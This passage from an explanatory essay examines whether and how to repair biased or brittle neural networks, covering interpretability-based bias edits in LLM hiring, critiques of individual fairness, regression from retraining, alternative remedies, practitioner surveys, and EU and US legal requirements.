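Karvonen and Marks tried this on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). As noted earlier, realistic prompts in their experiment produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. They made the prompts realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and instructions such as to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps appeared in both commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and models with public weights, such as Gemma-2 27B. Newer models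 have since replaced most of these.

The repair relies on the way a language model represents text. At each layer, the model turns the text into a long list of numbers, a, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A trait such as gender corresponds roughly to a direction, v, in that space. If v has length 1, the product a·v shows how far the point lies along the direction. Affine concept editing replaces that value with the same number, m, for every candidate:

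a′ = a + (m − a·v)·v

Suppose résumés with women's names typically have a value of 2 along the gender direction, and those with men's names have a value of 6. Setting m to 4 gives every résumé a value of 4 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. Later layers can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using simple artificial examples, then applied the edit to the realistic hiring prompts. The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 points in all. The repair therefore worked on text very different from the examples used to build it.

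The edit may not work for every cue. A direction that captures names could miss dialect, or the gendered wording in Keita and colleagues' résumés, because a model may represent those cues along other directions.

Many decisions can also change even when the gap between groups is small, as happened in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. After the edit, an employer would need to rerun the paired test as well as compare interview rates.

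Karvonen and Marks report that the edit largely preserved the models' performance. Some loss is likely if a trait's direction overlaps with useful information, as the theory of superposition would predict. An employer should also check how many decisions changed for reasons unrelated to race or gender, because the Editable Training result shows that an overall score can fail to reflect such changes.

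Unlike new weights, an edit made while the model runs has the advantage that a company can use it for some decisions and not others. A hospital could remove the patient's sex when the model is used to decide who gets an early appointment, but keep it when the model is used to recommend tests, where it can be medically relevant. But the edit requires access to the model's internal values, so users of a commercial model would have to ask its developer to apply it.

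## Whether these failures call for repair

Most of the repairs in these trials spoiled some correct answers, so the discovery of a failure is not enough to justify repairing a model. Researchers who develop repair methods usually give fuller reasons in the introductions to their papers. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Models in use give different decisions to people, or to inputs, that are alike in every relevant respect.
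2. These differences harm people.
3. Ordinary testing misses many of them.
4. Retraining a model is expensive, may need data that the owner no longer has, and can add new faults.

They conclude that owners should verify, debug and repair the models they use.

An early version of this argument came from the AI company DeepMind. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defined a bug as "any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification". By that definition, a biased or brittle decision is a bug like any other. In the paper's example, a network labels a photograph of a sloth as a race car, with more than 99% confidence, after each pixel value is changed by at most 0.0078. Sotoudeh and Thakur begin with the harm, writing that network mistakes have led to "loss of life" and wrongful arrests. Tian (2021), in *Detect and Repair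 Errors for DNN-based Software*, argues that proper testing could have prevented severe crashes of self-driving cars.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if repair also removes failures with fewer drawbacks than the alternatives. Kohli and colleagues didn't rely on that premise, because they proposed better tests, better training and formal proof rather than changes to a finished network's weights.

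### Who counts as alike

Paired tests show that models make different decisions about people whose records differ in one trait. Whether those people are alike in every relevant respect is a moral question, and Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that no measure of similarity can answer it neutrally.

Fleisher compares two imaginary universities. One trains a model on past admissions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they have less access to test preparation. Its model learns to do the same, so it treats a Black applicant who scored 1250 as similar to a white applicant who scored 1400. Yeom and Fredrikson's proof implies that both models are individually fair under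 some measure of distance between applicants. Anyone who objects to only one of them must already have a view about which uses of race are fair. Philosophers call this the problem of emptiness. The rule "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until somebody decides which cases are alike.

Some researchers try to learn the distance from the judgements of many people. Averaging removes random errors but not a prejudice that the judges share. If all the judges rate applicants from one district ten points too low, the average is also ten points too low.

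Fleisher adds that some values may not fit on a single scale. An admissions officer may be unable to choose between a gifted musician and a gifted mathematician. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better grade for the musician would decide it, but often it doesn't. A distance still has to express their difference as one number.

Searching for discriminatory pairs requires only a judgement that a particular trait should not change a particular decision, and that judgement is often already part of discrimination law. Fleisher points out, though, that a rule against any response to race also forbids a university from adding points to make up for disadvantage. The judgement is usually easier for brittleness, since people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shifted by one pixel shows the same thing.

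Consistency is also not enough for fairness. Fleisher describes a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants can still complain that it is unfair. The accept-everyone trap is similar, in that a repair satisfies its specification by making the model useless. Fleisher therefore recommends individual fairness as one tool among several, alongside statistics on groups.

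A model's owner may not need a complete definition of fairness to decide on a repair. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to compare two classifiers that are both imperfectly fair. It requires every claim of unfairness to rest on finite evidence about individuals, who could use that evidence to challenge a decision. Such comparisons suit repair well because the owner must choose between the original model and a changed one, and neither will be perfect.

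### Harm from weights and harm from institutions

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) object to treating fairness as something a model can have on its own. They write that "Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems", such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools inside them.

Their main example is a risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant. The developer may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the recommendations for two racial groups differ by no more than a stated amount. But the judge can ignore the recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends release for 70% of each group. If the judge overrules 10% of those recommendations in one group and 30% in the other, and follows all the rest, the release rates are 63% and 49%. The guarantee is still true of the tool,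 but it no longer describes what happens to defendants.

Selbst and colleagues also warn that a tool designed for one court may not suit another, and that mathematical definitions of fairness leave out the reasons for a decision. In American law, firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A paired test comes closer to this legal distinction than a group statistic, because it shows whether the trait changed the decision.

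*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to software that recommends vacancies to unemployed people. If a biased model shows a jobseeker fewer suitable jobs, employers may miss good applicants, and the jobseeker may need an explanation from a caseworker, a way to complain and a legal basis for a claim. New weights would correct the recommendations but provide none of these.

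The evidence on harm partly supports these critics. The hospital score that favoured White patients was biased because it predicted spending, and searching its internal calculations would not have corrected that choice. Some examples in the repair literature also fit the case for repair poorly. In one of three autonomous-car accidents that Tian lists, a Tesla's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, which may well have been brittleness. In another, a Google car hit a bus because it wrongly predicted that the bus driver would yield. Such cases, like the Uber crash in Arizona, show that errors by these systems can contribute to serious harm, but they seldom show that a biased or brittle decision was enough to cause it.

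However, the criticism is mainly a reason to fix more than the model. If a lender's software rejects applicants automatically, a decision that changes with the applicant's race is itself discrimination, even if the lender has other problems. The case for correcting the model is strongest when no one reviews its output before it affects people. It is weaker when the output is one piece of advice among many, or when the model's training target is wrong.

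### What ordinary tests miss

The premise about testing has the strongest support. Kohli and colleagues explain that accuracy on a held-out test set measures average performance, which can hide terrible results in particular cases. They describe software agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average but failed completely on some simple mazes. Random sampling almost never turned up such mazes, but a search designed to find failures did. In related work, searches took minutes to find failures that random tests would have taken days to find or would have missed.

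Tian's DeepTest altered road images, for example by adding rain or fog, and found thousands of errors in three leading models from a self-driving competition. Many of these errors may share a cause, so the count is a poor measure of how many separate faults there were.

Some missed failures can be found without a sophisticated search. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) mentions models for detecting malignant moles that performed well in development but were inaccurate on dark skin. Measuring accuracy separately for each skin colour would probably have revealed the problem. A developer should try such simple comparisons before using a verifier, though they won't reveal discriminatory pairs or deliberate attacks.

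How much a missed failure matters depends on how the network is used. A fault that affects one applicant in 100,000 may never affect anyone at a small lender, but it would affect about ten people a year at a company that processes a million applications annually. If an attacker can choose the input, how often the failure occurs naturally hardly matters.

### What retraining breaks and repair leaves

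Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet, a fairly small image classifier, takes days or weeks, and that privacy rules can oblige companies to delete the data they would need to retrain it. The long training time is a good reason to avoid retraining large models, but a poor one for the small networks in most fairness studies, where retraining can take about a second. Repair therefore saves the most time on large networks, where repair methods have so far performed worst.

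Retraining adds faults. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) reports an average regression rate, roughly the share of answers that went from right to wrong, of 1.53% on three image collections when only the random seed changed. A training method designed to keep the new network close to the old one reduced the rate to 0.69%. In the trial of 16 repair methods by You and colleagues, repairs spoiled a similar share of answers on average. The comparison is rough because the networks and data differed, but it does not support the idea that repair does much less damage than retraining.

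A repair also addresses only the failures that somebody has found. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, encountered this problem at the technology company Fujitsu. Many customers in this field are not computing experts and may expect a repaired network to behave like repaired ordinary software, with the fault gone and everything else unchanged. Some ask only that overall accuracy not fall, while others ask that no correct answer in the affected category become wrong.

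The Fujitsu team tested whether repair could meet these demands on a network that sorted car images into seven classes. They had 10,186 images and tried 66 combinations of settings, running each ten times. Their method selected weights that influenced the failures but not the correct answers, then searched for new values that scored well on

(share of failures corrected) + α·(share of sampled correct answers kept),

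plus terms for the network's error. A larger α protected more correct answers but corrected fewer failures. For partly hidden cars, the repairs kept overall accuracy from falling but still spoiled some individual answers. For images that showed the front or back of a car, the team found repairs that spoiled none, but accuracy barely improved. When they required that no correct answer change in either the training or the test data, they could correct very few failures, sometimes one and sometimes none.

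Another problem was that the scoring rule gave every corrected image the same credit, so the search favoured failures that were easy to correct or had many similar examples. In a fairness repair, the same rule could leave a small minority's failures until last because there are fewer of them.

You et al. also found that HybridRepair and Apricot corrected largely different mistakes, so each left many failures that the other could remove. HUDD, which retrains on typical failures, tended to overfit its few examples.

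Nakagawa and colleagues reply that removing known failures is still valuable, because a customer may need assurance that at least those are gone. This is convincing when each listed failure matters on its own, as with a forbidden instruction to an aircraft, but less so when the list is a sample of a much larger problem. The dispute over bugs and features matters here, because a model that relies on a fragile pattern will keep failing on new inputs until it stops using the pattern.

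### Choosing a remedy

Repair competes with several other remedies, and each can correct different things.

| Remedy | What it can correct | Main cost or risk | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | too many errors of one kind | more errors of the other kind | the scores are good but the cutoff is badly placed |
| Repair of the weights | a list of known failures | new errors elsewhere | failures are few and precise, and retraining is impractical |
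| Better training | gaps in the data, a wrong target, reliance on fragile patterns | data, computation and many other changed decisions | the owner knows the cause and has suitable data |
| New model | weaknesses of the old design | a full set of new tests | a clearly better model is available |
| Human review | individual wrong decisions | delay, expense and the reviewers' own bias | reviewers have time and independent evidence |
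| Withdrawal | every failure of the model | loss of its benefits | the stakes are high and no reliable check exists |

Changing the threshold is the quickest remedy, but it moves discriminatory pairs without removing them. In the loan network, the applicants at (6, 0) and (7, 0) differ only in age band. They score −0.2 and −0.4, so both are below the threshold of 0. If the lender lowers the threshold to −0.3, the network accepts the younger applicant and still rejects the older one, which creates a new discriminatory pair. The owner must also be willing to accept the drawbacks of the change. British police chiefs were not, and they reversed their higher threshold after a month.

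Better training is a suitable fix when the fault is in the data. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed a researcher whose model was especially inaccurate on names associated with one ethnic group. The researcher found datasets with more of those names and retrained the model. Repairing the model on a list of misread names might have corrected only those names. Tian similarly separates failures on single inputs from failures that affect whole classes, such as confusing two classes or being much less accurate on one of them. To fix class-level failures, Tian gives the affected classes more weight during retraining or adjusts the network's outputs when it is in use.

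Retraining without the protected attribute is usually the simplest remedy for discriminatory pairs in a small loan model, though the lender would still have to check for proxies.

Human review works only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer. Selbst and colleagues note that judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or may depart from it in biased ways. A clerk who sees only the score has no independent evidence to check it against, such as the second scan a doctor could order. Reviewing every case also removes much of the saving that led the owner to use a model.

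Selbst and colleagues would consider withdrawing a model, or never building it, much earlier than most engineers do. They recommend strongly resisting a new system when people dispute its purpose or when nobody can measure what matters. This is useful because a team that starts with a model tends to look only for ways to improve it. But someone still has to make the decision after a model is withdrawn, so its owner should compare it with whatever would replace it. Before risk scores existed, for example, judges relied on probation officers' recommendations, which could also be biased.

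Repairing the weights therefore seems best suited to a fairly narrow set of cases, such as a small control network with precise safety rules. It can also be a temporary fix while the owner prepares a better model.

### Why developers seldom use repair tools

You and colleagues give two reasons why companies have not adopted these tools, both from earlier interviews with 22 developers in a variety of fields (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*). Practitioners lacked confidence in the tools because the published results were hard to compare, and they feared that correcting wrong answers would damage robustness, fairness or answers that users had learned to trust. The later trial of 16 methods largely confirmed this fear. In the interviews, developers also described new errors after updates, differences between test results and live performance,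 and trouble collecting test data.

Other developers have not heard of the tools. Balayn and colleagues gave 18 practitioners an imaginary image classifier and asked whether they would deploy it or correct it first. All 18 had worked with data or machine learning in companies or public bodies for at least three years, but most did not know the research on debugging, and they often missed faults in the model.

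Zohra and Johnson offer more detailed reasons from a much smaller group. Their online recruitment survey drew 228 responses, 172 of which passed an attention check. They had interviewed four people when they published their early results. All four were academic researchers, and only one mentioned industry experience, so their views illustrate possible reasons but don't show how common those reasons are. The interviewees often traced bad output to badly formatted data. They complained that tools had confusing documentation and that tutorials explained how to build a model but not how to debug one. One doubted that a single tool for testing, debugging and repair could keep up as data changed.

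Two other studies report similar obstacles. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* found that practitioners struggled to apply academic definitions of fairness and lacked suitable tools and time, according to its 2025 conference summary. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, based on 87 survey responses and seven interviews, identified drops in model performance as one of two major problems when running tests.

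These studies weaken the claim that companies need repair in the narrow sense of changing selected weights, since many practitioners seem to want better data, clearer diagnoses and updates that break less. The studies don't show that developers consider the failures unimportant, since the researcher with the name classifier corrected a bias without any repair tool.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties about accuracy, robustness and bias on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. They must examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful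 discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act sets no general numerical limit, such as a maximum share of decisions that may change with a person's race.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that delays them, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include a lender's credit model, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

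The amendment has already made some tests for bias easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. Without data on applicants' ethnicity, a lender cannot compare its error rates between ethnic groups.

The Act does not specifically require repair. If a provider has reason to believe that a high-risk system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. A provider could comply by repairing the weights, retraining the model or replacing it. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, so even a small repair may need legal review.

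American employment law can create pressure to repair a model without requiring it. Selbst and colleagues describe the doctrine of disparate impact as of 2019. Under a federal guideline, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group is a warning sign. The employer can then defend its hiring test as related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. If a repaired hiring model selected equally good workers with a smaller disparity, a claimant could present it as that alternative.
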